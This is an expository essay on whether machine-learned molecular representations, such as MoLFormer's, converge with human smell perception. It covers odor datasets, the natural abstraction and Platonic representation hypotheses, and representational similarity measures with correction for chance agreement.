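# Whether machine-learned representations of smell match human perception, and what that implies for learning human values

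## Why smell has no simple scale like color or pitch

Smell starts when airborne molecules reach receptor cells high in the nose. Chemists have tried for more than a century to work out how a molecule's structure determines its smell, but they still have no general rule. A machine-learning model can turn each molecule into a list of numbers, and researchers can then check whether molecules that smell alike to people get similar numbers. If they do, and nobody taught the model to sort molecules that way, the model has learned something close to a human concept on its own. This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to, because nobody has a formula for human values either. An AI system will probably have to learn those values from examples to respect them.

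Color or pitch would be an easier test of whether a machine's representation matches human perception, but a less informative one. A computer that receives wavelengths and places orange between red and yellow may only have kept its inputs in order. Wavelength maps to color and frequency to pitch, while the path from chemical structure to smell is poorly understood (Lee, Mayhew and colleagues, 2022, *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Human Olfactory Perception*). Pitch rises steadily with frequency. Color is less simple, since two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical, but the eye has only three types of color receptor, and all of them respond to wavelength. Color space therefore has three dimensions, two for the color itself and one for the total intensity of the light (Giaffar, Shuvaev and colleagues, 2024, *The primacy model and the structure of olfactory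 space*).

### Many receptors, and no agreed axes

Humans have about 400 types of olfactory receptor. According to *Odors as cognitive constructs* (Doty, 2025), a review of attempts to classify smells, these are spread over 6 to 10 million cells, each with one type. A single receptor type responds to many different molecules, and a single molecule usually activates several types, so the brain has to recognize a smell from the pattern across receptors. Biologists call this a combinatorial code. A few important odorants, such as pheromones, have their own receptor, as Knaden notes in a commentary.

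Nobody can yet read this code. Doty reports that for more than 80 percent of human smell receptors, researchers have not established which molecules activate them. Mixtures make the code harder to read because one ingredient can block a receptor that another would activate, and most everyday smells are mixtures of dozens of ingredients or more.

The number of odorous molecules is also enormous. Giaffar and colleagues put the number of volatile molecules in the millions. *Drawing the Borders of Olfactory Space* estimates that there are over 30 billion odorous compounds, counting small organic molecules that could exist as well as those that do. An older estimate was 10,000. The paper also finds that the features governing whether a molecule can travel to the receptors are enough to separate odorous from odorless molecules almost perfectly (a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing).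 Predicting what a molecule smells of is therefore harder than predicting whether it smells.

People have proposed scales for smell many times. In the 19th century Septimus Piesse set odors on a musical scale, with camphor an octave above middle C. Later theorists tied odor to the frequencies at which molecules vibrate, which would have given smell its own version of wavelength. Doty collects the evidence against these vibration theories. For instance, replacing the hydrogen in acetophenone with a heavier isotope changes the vibrations but not the smell. John Amoore modeled smell on primary colors instead and proposed seven primary odors. For most of them he imagined a receptor site shaped to fit the odor's molecules, such as an oval basin about 9 ångströms long for camphor-like smells. After studying people who cannot smell particular substances, he came to think there were far more than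 seven primaries.

### Where similar structure fails to predict similar smell

Carvone, a main component of both spearmint oil and caraway oil, has two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. They contain the same atoms joined in the same order. The review *Carvone-Rich Essential Oils and Their Agrobiological Interactions* (2026) states that they share their physical and chemical properties, apart from the direction in which they rotate polarized light. Yet (R)-carvone smells of spearmint and (S)-carvone of caraway. The difference arises in the nose, where the receptors are proteins, which are themselves left- or right-handed. *Supersensitive detection and discrimination of enantiomers by dorsal olfactory receptors* reports that, in mice, the receptors most sensitive to one carvone are partly different from those most sensitive to the other.

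Doty notes that the mirror-image pairs with different smells generally have rigid molecules, and that flexible ones tend to smell the same. The two forms of carvone do smell different, but a chemical code that lists only which atom is joined to which has the same entry for both. A model that works only from such a code therefore cannot distinguish spearmint from caraway, however much data it gets.

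Sell's triplets, named after the chemist Charles Sell, are a more general form of this problem. A triplet is a set of three molecules in which the two most alike in structure are not the two that smell most alike. Lee and colleagues constructed 41 new ones, each with a known odorant as its anchor, one new molecule close to the anchor in structure, and one far from it. Their model predicted that the structurally distant molecule would smell closer to the anchor. Trained panelists smelled the three together and rated how far apart they smelled, and their ratings generally agreed with the prediction. The result shows that people can find dozens of such triplets with a good enough model, but it doesn't show how common they are among molecules in general, because the researchers used the model to select them.

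*Is It Possible to Predict the Odor of a Molecule* (2019) describes three closely related lactones that smell minty, buttery and camphor-like. *Hierarchies of smell* (Sajan, Sluis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates that adding a single methyl group, one carbon atom with three hydrogens, can leave a smell unchanged or abolish it. Yet molecules from at least five distinct structural classes all smell musky. With sound, by contrast, a small change in frequency always makes a small change in pitch.

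### What people report about smells

No instrument measures how something smells to a person, so every study relies on what people report. In *Can Transformers Smell Like Humans?*, Taleb, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) sort these reports into descriptors from experts, ratings on scales, and judgments of how similar two smells are.

An odor descriptor is a word such as "fruity" or "musky". Experts in the fragrance and flavor trade attach several to each molecule, which produces a large table of yes-or-no labels. The largest collection in common use merges two trade databases, GoodScents and Leffingwell. Its size is a great advantage, but Bierling, Croy and colleagues (2025) point out in *A dataset of laymen olfactory perception for 74 mono-molecular odors* that for many expert databases, outsiders don't know how the words were chosen, how many people smelled the molecules, or how their opinions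 were combined into one entry. The trade also favors pleasant smells. In a collection that Sajan and colleagues merged from seven such sources, 1,982 of the training molecules are labeled fruity and only 215 camphor-like.

Ratings come from ordinary people who move a slider or tick a box for each word on a fixed list. In *Olfactory perception of chemically diverse molecules*, Keller and Vosshall (2016) had volunteers rate intensity, pleasantness and familiarity along with 20 descriptors. The volunteers said they didn't know 70 percent of the smells they could perceive, and they often resorted to the word "chemical" for unfamiliar ones. A fixed list can also suggest answers, so Bierling and colleagues asked for a free description before showing the scales.

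In similarity judgments, people smell two things and say how alike they are, without using descriptors. Snitz, Yablonka and colleagues collected such judgments for mixtures in *Predicting Odor Perceptual Similarity from Odor Structure* (2013). Ravia, Snitz and colleagues extended the work to mixtures whose ingredients differ in strength in *A measure of smell enables the creation of olfactory metamers* (2020). Doty doubts that this method avoids language entirely, because people may try to recall names for the smells while they compare them. Still, it comes closest to measuring the distance between smells directly.

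| Dataset | What people smelled | Who judged | What they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodScents-Leffingwell | 4,983 single molecules | Trade experts | Any of 138 descriptors, yes or no |
| Keller and Vosshall | 480 single molecules at two concentrations | 55 people | Sliders from 0 to 100 |
| Bierling and colleagues | 74 single molecules | 1,227 people, most of whom smelled ten each | Free descriptions, eight scales, 16 yes-or-no labels |
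| Snitz and colleagues | 64 mixtures | 139 people | Similarity of pairs |
| Ravia and colleagues | 242 mixtures | 199 people | Similarity of pairs, 49,788 judgments in all |

### What a model learns, and from what

To compare human smell perception with a machine, researchers need the machine's own arrangement of smells. Chemists have long used molecular fingerprints, rows of digits that record which fragments a molecule contains, but they choose the rules for making a fingerprint in advance. A learned representation, also called an embedding, comes out of training. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another using adjustable weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the network performs some task well. Researchers take one of the intermediate lists, a by-product of this process, as the representation.

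For example, MoLFormer, the model that Taleb and colleagues examine, reads molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes out a structure as a line of text. Researchers take 768 numbers from its last layer for each molecule. Nobody decided what any of these numbers should stand for, but researchers can treat them as coordinates, so that each molecule becomes a point. They can then compare the arrangement of these points with a perceptual space, in which the distance between two smells represents how different they seem to a person.

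Suppose a model arranges smells as people do, for example by placing two musks with very different structures side by side. How much this agreement means depends on the data the model learned from.

A model that predicts smell may have learned from human odor descriptions. Lee and colleagues trained their network on the GoodScents-Leffingwell descriptors and took from it a representation they call the principal odor map. Such a model can do well on molecules outside its training data, which is evidence of a learnable link between structure and smell. But people supplied the category of musk, along with thousands of labeled examples.

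Language models learn from text, which includes many descriptions of what things smell like. Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, found that language models answered questions about smell better when given a compound's name than when given its structure in SMILES. They infer that the models rely on associations between words. If so, the models could agree with people about smell because they repeat what people have written.

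MoLFormer was trained on large chemical databases to fill in hidden pieces of SMILES strings, and its training data contained no odor words. If the distances it assigns between molecules match human judgments, it was not trained to produce that match. Only this kind of agreement counts as representational convergence, the tendency of separately trained learners to arrive at similar representations without being trained to match each other. Representational alignment is broader and covers any measured agreement, whatever its cause. A model trained on odor descriptors can therefore score very high on alignment without providing evidence of convergence.

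The method of comparison can reintroduce some human guidance. To test MoLFormer against descriptors and ratings, Taleb and colleagues first use human answers to fit a simple model on top of its representations. With similarity judgments, they can skip the fitting and compare distances directly. This makes the Snitz and Ravia similarity data more important to the question of convergence than their modest size suggests.

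### A basis without a simple scale

Smell has a physical basis. Receptors respond to molecules, and there are some simple regularities. Esters tend to smell fruity, and Keller and Vosshall found that the more sulfur atoms a molecule has, the more people call it "garlic", "fish" or "decayed". But nobody has found a short list of properties that accounts for smell in general.

Over a hundred years ago Alexander Graham Bell said that there could be no science of odor until someone could measure the likenesses and differences between smells. Snitz and colleagues took up the challenge with software that computes 1,433 chemical properties for any molecule. They first measured the distance between every ingredient of one mixture and every ingredient of the other, and averaged. This failed badly; it implied that a mixture should smell least like itself. They then added up the properties of all the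 ingredients, so that each mixture became a single vector (a list of numbers with a direction in space), and took the angle between two such vectors U and V:

θ = arccos( U·V / (|U| |V|) )

Smaller angles went with more similar smells. They searched the 1,433 properties for the most useful ones and kept 21. On held-out comparisons, the correlation between angle and judged similarity then reached a magnitude of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. That figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy because some of those mixtures shared ingredients. In another set of mixtures with no ingredient in common, the correlation was 0.52 in magnitude.

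Ravia and colleagues improved the measure by giving stronger-smelling ingredients more weight, and its correlation on new molecules was 0.76. They also used it to design pairs of mixtures that share no molecule but that people cannot tell apart, just as two different lights can look the same color. A few years earlier, *Quality-space theory in olfaction* (2014) had noted that nobody had identified such a pair.

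So smell has a basis of some kind, but it does not look like wavelength. The 21 properties include, for example, an autocorrelation of atomic volumes along the molecule, which is clearly not a natural axis of smell. When Snitz and colleagues drew thousands of random sets of 21 properties, roughly one in twenty did at least as well as these. Researchers still dispute how many dimensions smell has, and its basis may lie partly outside the molecule's structure, for instance in the metabolism of living things.

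Doty goes further and thinks it highly improbable that any general theory will tie odor qualities closely to physical dimensions, because experience and language shape those qualities so heavily. The angle measure counts against the strongest version of that view, at least for similarity, though Ravia and colleagues calculate that it leaves 42 percent of the variation in people's judgments unexplained. Doty also quotes an older remark by the chemist R. W. Moncrieff that seems more accurate. Moncrieff said that molecular structure is "only half the story", and that the other half is in the receptors and brain of the person smelling. A model trained only on molecules has access to just the first half. It could pick up thousands of chemical properties, and there is no obvious reason it would give weight to the ones that matter to people.

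## Why different learners might form the same concepts

A model trained only on molecules might still emphasize the properties that matter to people, if the structure of the world makes some ways of summarizing it more useful than others. Learners that share nothing except the world they study could then form similar concepts. Two hypotheses give reasons to expect this, one from theoretical work on AI alignment and the other from comparisons of neural networks. Both have serious critics.

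### Summaries that survive distance

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, explained the natural abstraction hypothesis in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). An abstraction here is a short summary that leaves out most of the detail of a complicated thing. Physical things affect each other directly only when they are close together, so any effect on something far away has to pass through everything in between, and noise wipes out most of the detail on the way. Wentworth proved, for worlds with this kind of locality, that the only information that still matters far away is information that survives every step almost perfectly, a result called the telephone theorem. A brain or computer that predicts distant events has to rely on that information.

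A liter of air in a sealed bottle contains more than 10²² molecules, and a full description would list a position and a velocity for each. The molecules keep colliding, so the slightest error in the list grows until the list is useless for prediction. But collisions don't change the number of molecules, the volume of the bottle or the total energy, and these three quantities fix the temperature and the pressure. You need the pressure to predict whether the cork will pop and the temperature to predict how fast an ice cube beside the bottle will melt, but the path of any single molecule doesn't help with either prediction.

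Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give an exact definition of such a summary. Take two well-separated regions of the gas, X₁ and X₂, and a candidate summary Λ. They call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once you know Λ, you learn nothing more about one region by examining the other. Redundancy means that you can work out Λ from either region alone. Temperature very nearly meets both conditions, because a thermometer gives the same reading in either region and the detailed motions in the two regions are otherwise unrelated.

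Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two regions but think about them in different terms, and each one's terms fully account for the connection between the regions. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's summary is a natural latent, Bob's terms must contain it. Bob's terms account for everything the regions have in common, and that includes Alice's summary, because she can work it out from either region alone. They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could memorize either the first region or the second and use that as his description. Alice's summary must be recoverable in both cases, which is the redundancy condition.

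The theorem's conditions rarely hold exactly, so another version includes error terms. In one worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails won, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is nearly fair, the same side wins both times. Someone who has seen the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about who won the first, compared with 1 bit for a pure guess. Anyone who knows the coin's bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

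A system can contain a summary without using it. If Bob has memorized every molecule in a region, he can calculate the temperature, but what he has memorized need not place warm gases near other warm gases. Wentworth and Lorell expect real systems to use the summary, though this is an intuition that the theorem does not establish. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for the connection between the parts, so a system that can pass on only a little information will often use it. It also contains all the information that you could get from any one of the parts, whichever one you had, which is useful to a system that can't depend on every input.

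### Three claims in one hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that good summaries exist, humans use them, and machines will use them too. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

The telephone theorem makes it plausible that good summaries exist, but it doesn't show that they are short. Wentworth gets that conclusion by assuming that most information is lost as it passes through a system, which is clearly true of gases but less clear elsewhere. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that some systems have no natural latent.

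To support the claim about humans, Wentworth points to how children learn words. There are at least 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible one-megabyte images, and a rule for "apple" has to classify each one as apple or not apple. A child who considered all possible rules would need roughly as many examples as there are images, but real children need only one or two. They must therefore start with a short list of things a word could plausibly mean, and natural abstractions would explain where the list comes from. This is good evidence that people share a list, but weaker evidence that the list comes from the world, because children also have similar brains and senses.

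The claim about machines is the least secure. In his AXRP interview, Wentworth notes that a system can perform well without sensible concepts. It could encrypt its inputs and decrypt its outputs, giving perfect answers while everything in between looked like noise. He thinks training discourages such solutions because they are fragile, and that both training and evolution favor solutions that still work after small changes. He also said that his mathematics did not yet deal explicitly with agents.

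### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The second hypothesis is that as neural networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, based on cases in which networks with different designs, training goals and data represented things in similar ways. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. On this view, photographs and sentences are like two sets of shadows cast by the same events, and a model trained on either could recover the statistics of those events.

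Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures that would lead different networks to similar representations. First, the more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations work for all of them. A network that only distinguishes cats from dogs can use almost any representation, but very few also work for judging distances, reading signs and writing captions. Second, if there is a best representation, large networks are more likely to get near it, and so near each other, while small ones may each settle for a different compromise. Third, although a large network could fit the same data in many complicated ways, training tends to find simple fits, and Huh and colleagues argue that this tendency grows with network size.

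They also work out a simplified case in mathematical detail. Imagine a world that consists of separate events, and a learner that only has to judge whether two observations tend to occur close together in time. It does best if the similarity it assigns to observations a and b (the dot product of their two lists of numbers) equals their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

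The value is high when a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose also that every kind of observation captures each event completely, so that each event has exactly one picture and one description. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the matching descriptions do, so a learner that sees only pictures and a learner that reads only descriptions will learn the same similarities.

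Huh and colleagues used color as a test case. They derived one arrangement of colors from which colors appear near each other in photographs, and others from language models. Each roughly matched the layout of human color perception. The language models had never received wavelengths as input, so the match can't be explained by a model simply preserving the order of its inputs. But both sources carry human influence. People who see color wrote the text, and digital images store color in red, green and blue channels, a scheme designed around the three receptor types of the human eye. A molecule's structural formula isn't adapted to the human nose in this way, so smell is a cleaner test.

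Some critics accept that representations align but dispute what this means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a statistical model of reality is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. It also notes that the mathematical argument depends heavily on observations that lose no information. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the measured alignment may be spurious correlation. It also distinguishes a modest reading of the hypothesis, that models converge on the structure behind their observations, from the much stronger reading that they recover reality itself. The modest reading is enough for the question about smell. Even that reading may be too strong, since Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that after correction for chance, models mostly agree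 only about which items are close neighbors.

### Different senses and different goals

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an online essay, argues against the natural abstraction hypothesis. It claims that when two systems share concepts, this is almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. If one system has a color camera and another has a black-and-white camera, only the first will form the concept "blue". Somebody who could smell but not see or hear would presumably have different concepts from a sighted person with no sense of smell, although both live in the same world.

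Different goals can also lead learners to form different concepts. The essay describes a game on a grid of 36 black or white squares, in which a player moves around and flips colors. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making the center black and the rim white. If both have to keep their strategies short, the first will form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the second will form "center" and "rim". They have no reason to share a concept, even though they see the same grid in the same way. The author worries that once defenders of the hypothesis require similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it amounts to little more than the claim that identical systems think alike.

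Someone replying below the essay concedes less than this. They agree that the systems must live in mostly the same environment, but say that different senses only raise the level of ability at which concepts converge. Humans can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts once people had the science to detect them. Different goals shouldn't matter either, as long as they require broad abilities and the system acquires them. The replier adds that a failure to converge under different goals would be among the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis. This reply answers the charge that the hypothesis is trivial, but it also limits the hypothesis to quite capable systems, which excludes the players in the grid game because their abilities are far too narrow.

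Huh and colleagues make similar concessions. Their argument covers only systems that have to do well on many tasks, and they accept that special-purpose systems may find shortcuts of their own. They also accept that two models can't fully converge if their inputs contain different information. The overlap between the inputs limits how closely the models can agree. In a preliminary test, they shortened detailed image captions step by step, and language models agreed better with vision models when the captions were more detailed. In smell, any learner whose chemical code leaves out handedness faces such a limit, because it can't tell the two forms of carvone apart.

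### Shared data, and concepts beyond ours

Two models may also agree because people made both of their training sets. Photographs show what people thought worth photographing, and captions describe what people noticed. Huh and colleagues raise a related concern that researchers often set out to build systems that resemble human intelligence, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds are possible. In defense of their view, they cite an experiment in which researchers connected part of a network trained on one collection of photographs to part of a network trained on another, with a simple learned layer in between, and the combined network still performed well. The agreement therefore doesn't depend on one particular dataset, but people took the photographs in both collections, so a common human source could still explain it.

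Alignment also depends on the inputs used for the comparison. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation is produced by both the trained model and the data run through it, so the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment completely. If a smell study tested only fruity esters and garlicky sulfur compounds, nearly any chemical code would appear to match human perception.

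Another objection concerns systems much more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has written that AI thought "is utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky comes down to this point. As he understands it, Yudkowsky expects the concepts of AI systems to diverge further from human ones as the systems grow more powerful. Huh and colleagues, by contrast, expect more capable models to agree more with each other, and therefore with people if the human brain is under the same pressures. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10 to 20 percent, and he would consider a 99 percent chance of catastrophe reasonable if it were true.

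Yudkowsky gave a more moderate account in a comment on the same post. He wouldn't be surprised if an AI had a distinct concept of electrons. He expects AI and human concepts to differ more when they concern possible actions, and most when their boundaries depend on how the thinker's own mind works. He includes human values in this last group. His example is "easy to understand", which people tend to treat as a property of the thing itself, although it depends on who is trying to understand it.

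This distinction is more useful for smell than the general dispute about alien minds. Which molecules count as musky may depend on the human nose, even though people speak of muskiness as a property of the molecule, like an electron's charge. If so, "musky" is closer to "easy to understand", which depends on the person as well as the thing being described.

### What each view predicts for smell

If odor categories reflect structure in the world, a learner without human labels should find them. It should place musks near one another despite their different chemical structures, and its distances between molecules should follow people's judgments of similarity. If the categories instead reflect accidents of human receptors, only a model trained on human descriptions could learn them. Humans have about 400 receptor types, and evolution could have produced a different set. Two unrelated molecules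 may smell alike only because they happen to activate the same receptors, which a chemical database would not show.

The two views overlap. Receptors are physical objects that respond to a molecule's size, shape and charge, so even an accidental set of receptors would produce categories with some chemical regularity. That regularity can explain the link between sulfur and garlic without any deep convergence. A fairer test is whether a learned representation matches people better than an unlearned molecular fingerprint does. If it doesn't, training has added nothing about human perception beyond what the chemistry already contained. The Platonic hypothesis also predicts that larger and more broadly trained models will come closer to human judgments. Yudkowsky's view, as Wentworth reports it, would allow the match to improve for a while and then get worse.

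The angle measure that Snitz and colleagues developed is weak evidence for convergence. They needed human judgments to choose its chemical properties, but some random sets of properties did just as well, so a learner could pick up the information people use without finding one particular combination. Most random sets did worse, though, so the learner would still need some reason to prefer the sets that work.

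The definition of a natural latent gives a reason for doubt. The theory predicts that a model such as MoLFormer, which learns by filling in hidden pieces of molecules, will form summaries that can be inferred independently from different pieces of a molecule. Smell often can't be inferred this way. If adding a single methyl group can abolish a smell, the deciding information is in one place and can't be inferred from the rest of the molecule. A model could therefore become excellent at completing molecules without needing to represent what they smell like.

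Smell might be redundant at the scale of mixtures rather than single molecules. A ripening fruit gives off many odorous molecules at once, and any of several could reveal that it is ripe. Ripeness would then be the natural summary, and the molecules would correspond to the regions of gas in Wentworth and Lorell's example. The argument of Huh and colleagues also applies to mixtures, since it concerns which things occur together, and people smell molecules together in fruit, smoke and rotting meat. MoLFormer processes molecules one at a time. If it failed to organize them as people do, odor categories might still reflect structure in the world that no single molecule contains. The failure would be stronger evidence against convergence if models with data on which molecules occur together in nature also failed.

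## How agreement between representations is measured, and what survives correction for chance

To test these predictions, researchers need a measure of how well two arrangements of smells agree. A model's numbers don't correspond one to one with people's ratings, so researchers usually compare something both have, such as the distances between smells or each smell's nearest neighbors. Two representations can agree closely on one measure and hardly at all on another.

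### Ways to compare two representations

A linear probe tests what a simple model can read out of a representation. Researchers leave the trained network as it is and fit a weighted sum of its numbers to a human rating, such as pleasantness. If x₁ to x_d are the numbers for one molecule, the predicted rating is

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b that minimize the squared error on molecules with known ratings, usually with a penalty on large weights. In *Beyond Predictive Accuracy*, Huang and Sun (2026) use the penalized version, ridge regression, to audit general-purpose chemistry models on smell.

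A probe can predict smell ratings accurately even when the model's distances between molecules don't match human perception. Suppose one of MoLFormer's 768 numbers tracked pleasantness exactly and the other 767 had nothing to do with smell. A probe could predict pleasantness perfectly from that one number, but the distances between molecules would depend almost entirely on the other 767. Huang and Sun therefore treat successful prediction and matching distances as separate claims that need separate evidence.

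Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances directly and needs no fitting. A set of n items contains m = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Researchers rank the pairs from closest to farthest in each representation and correlate the two rankings. If there are no ties, the correlation is

RSA = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. RSA ignores the sizes of the distances and keeps only their order. It also counts every pair equally. In a large set most pairs are not much alike, so the score depends mainly on how the two sides order the unlike pairs.

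Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of one model's numbers and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xa, Yb)

Here X and Y hold the two models' numbers for all the items, and a and b are the weights. The method then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the correlations are often averaged to give an overall score. Stretching or skewing a representation doesn't change its CCA score if another linear step could undo the change. For example, if a model multiplied one of its numbers by a thousand, the distances between items would change greatly and many items would get new neighbors, but the score would stay the same. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) questions whether a measure should be unaffected by such changes,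 since some standard network operations stretch a representation in this way and alter the network's behavior.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does register stretching. It first shifts each representation so that its average is zero, then makes a table K of the dot products between every two items. The score measures how well the two tables match:

CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √( Σ K_A(i, j)² · Σ K_B(i, j)² )

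CKA ignores rotation and overall size, and it gives most weight to the directions in which items differ most. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) found that CKA revealed consistent relationships between the layers of networks trained from different random starting points, while CCA and linear regression did not. However, if a model stored the same number a hundred times, its distances and dot products would change even though it contained no new information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that RSA and CKA are both affected by such duplication and by uneven scaling, so a low score need not mean that two models have nothing in common.

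Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap drops nearly all of this detail. For each item i, researchers find its k nearest neighbors in each representation, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and count how many appear in both lists:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

This measure doesn't account for how far away the neighbors are or for anything outside the two lists. Two models could get a perfect score even if the distance between the fruity smells and the musky smells was quite different in each.

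### Four odors worked through

Take four odors, A to D, which form six pairs. People and a model each rank the pairs from most to least alike:

| | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Model | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Each pair's two ranks differ by one place, so Σd² is 6 and RSA is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. For both people and the model, A and B are each other's nearest neighbors, as are C and D, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1. Chance would give 1/3, because each odor has three possible neighbors. With k = 2 the overlap falls to 0.75, because C's two nearest odors include B for people but A for the model, and D has a similar mismatch. Chance would give 2/3.

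Four odors are too few to establish anything, even with two high scores. There are 24 ways to attach the names A to D to the model's four points, and in 8 of them every odor has the same nearest neighbor in the model as it does for people. An RSA of 0.83 or more occurs in only 2 of the 24. One is the correct labeling. The other swaps A and B in the model and matches people even better, with a correlation of 0.94.

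### Why unrelated representations can score high

Larger sets of items make accidents like this less likely, but raw scores still include some chance agreement. This agreement tends to grow with the size of the neural network, so larger models can appear more alike even if their representations have not converged.

Part of the problem is width, the number of numbers that a model uses for each item. In a space with many directions and few items, random points all end up at about the same distance from one another. Two unrelated representations of this kind have nearly the same table of dot products, and CKA counts that as agreement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average score when the items are paired at random:

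chance CKA = √(PR_A · PR_B) / (n − 1)

The participation ratio (PR) is the effective number of directions in which a representation varies. If two representations each varied evenly in 37 directions, a test on 75 molecules would give an average CKA of 0.5 even if they were unrelated. Greater width also exaggerates real agreement. Gröger and colleagues construct a case in which two representations share a fixed amount of information, and prove that with a fixed number of items, the measured CKA approaches 1 as width increases, however small the shared part.

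Having more layers also inflates the scores. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network should match which layer of another, so researchers often compare every pair and report the best score. Networks with 12 and 40 layers allow 480 comparisons, and the best of 480 chance scores will be well above a typical one. When Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated networks, the best raw CKA was higher for networks with 128 layers than for those with 2.

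Chance affects some measures more than others. In the same simulations, RSA's chance level stayed near zero at every width, although a search over layers can still raise it. The chance level of neighbor overlap is k/(n − 1) at any width, where k is the number of neighbors and n is the number of items. For 10 neighbors, this is about 0.01 with 1,024 items but 0.14 with the 74 molecules in the dataset of Bierling and colleagues. An overlap of 0.14 in a smell study with those numbers would therefore be no better than chance.

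### Correcting by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth by shuffling the pairing between the two sides. Suppose the items are images with captions. They leave the vision model's points in place and reassign the captions at random. This destroys any real link between the two sides but leaves the width, the number of items and the spread of each representation unchanged. Several hundred shuffles give the range of scores that chance can produce. The threshold c is roughly the score that only 5 percent of shuffles exceed, and for measures with a maximum of 1 the corrected score is

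corrected = max( (raw − c) / (1 − c), 0 )

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and a perfect score remains 1. For a search over layers, each shuffle is applied to all layers at once, the whole search is repeated and the best score is recorded, so the threshold also accounts for the search. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then picking the best doesn't work, because scores for unrelated networks still rise with depth.

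They applied this correction to the main evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. Before correction, more capable language models agreed better with vision models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score was 0.86, and correction reduced it to 0.45. For a version of CKA designed to remove chance inflation, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. For overlap among the 10 nearest neighbors, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

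After correction, all 204 pairings still scored above chance on CKA, so some global agreement remained. But its growth with ability, which had been the evidence for convergence, largely disappeared. The narrower claim that survives is that representations converge on neighbors but not on distances, which Gröger and colleagues call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

The correction may remove too much. Shi and colleagues found that when researchers search over layers, the pair with the highest chance level sets the threshold, even if a different pair has the best real match. Across three sizes of the language model LLaMA-1, the correlation between size and CKA went from 0.68 to −0.85 after correction. In another family, Pythia, it hardly changed (0.93 to 0.89). When they fixed the layer in advance, correction didn't reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. But their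 results also depended on how they prepared the data. In one family, normalizing the models' numbers differently changed the correlation from 0.70 to −1.00. Whether representations converge globally therefore remains open, but the result for neighbors has held up better.

### Relations and distances

Neighbor overlap is local and considers only which items go together, while CKA covers the whole set and also depends on numerical values. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a measure that covers the whole set but does not compare distances. The measure builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

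In the four-odor example, people's tree has the links AB, CD and BC, and the model's has AB, CD and AC. Two of the three links match, for a score of 0.67.

You et al. used the same 204 pairings and correction for chance. Every pairing shared more links than chance would produce, and the overlap generally increased with model size. On this measure, relations converge across the whole set as well as among neighbors.

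They then asked whether the models also agree about distances. Each shared neighbor or link now earned full credit only if both models gave it the same length, after putting their distances on a common scale:

credit = exp( −|log L_A − log L_B| / t )

L_A and L_B are the link's lengths in the two models, and a smaller t makes the rule stricter. With t = 1, a link that is twice as long in one model as in the other gets half credit. With t = 0.1, a 7 percent difference in length halves the credit.

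| Difference in length that halves the credit | Neighbor overlap that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths ignored | 100% | 100% |
| Factor of 2 | 86% | 83% |
| 7% | 39% | 35% |
| 0.7% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

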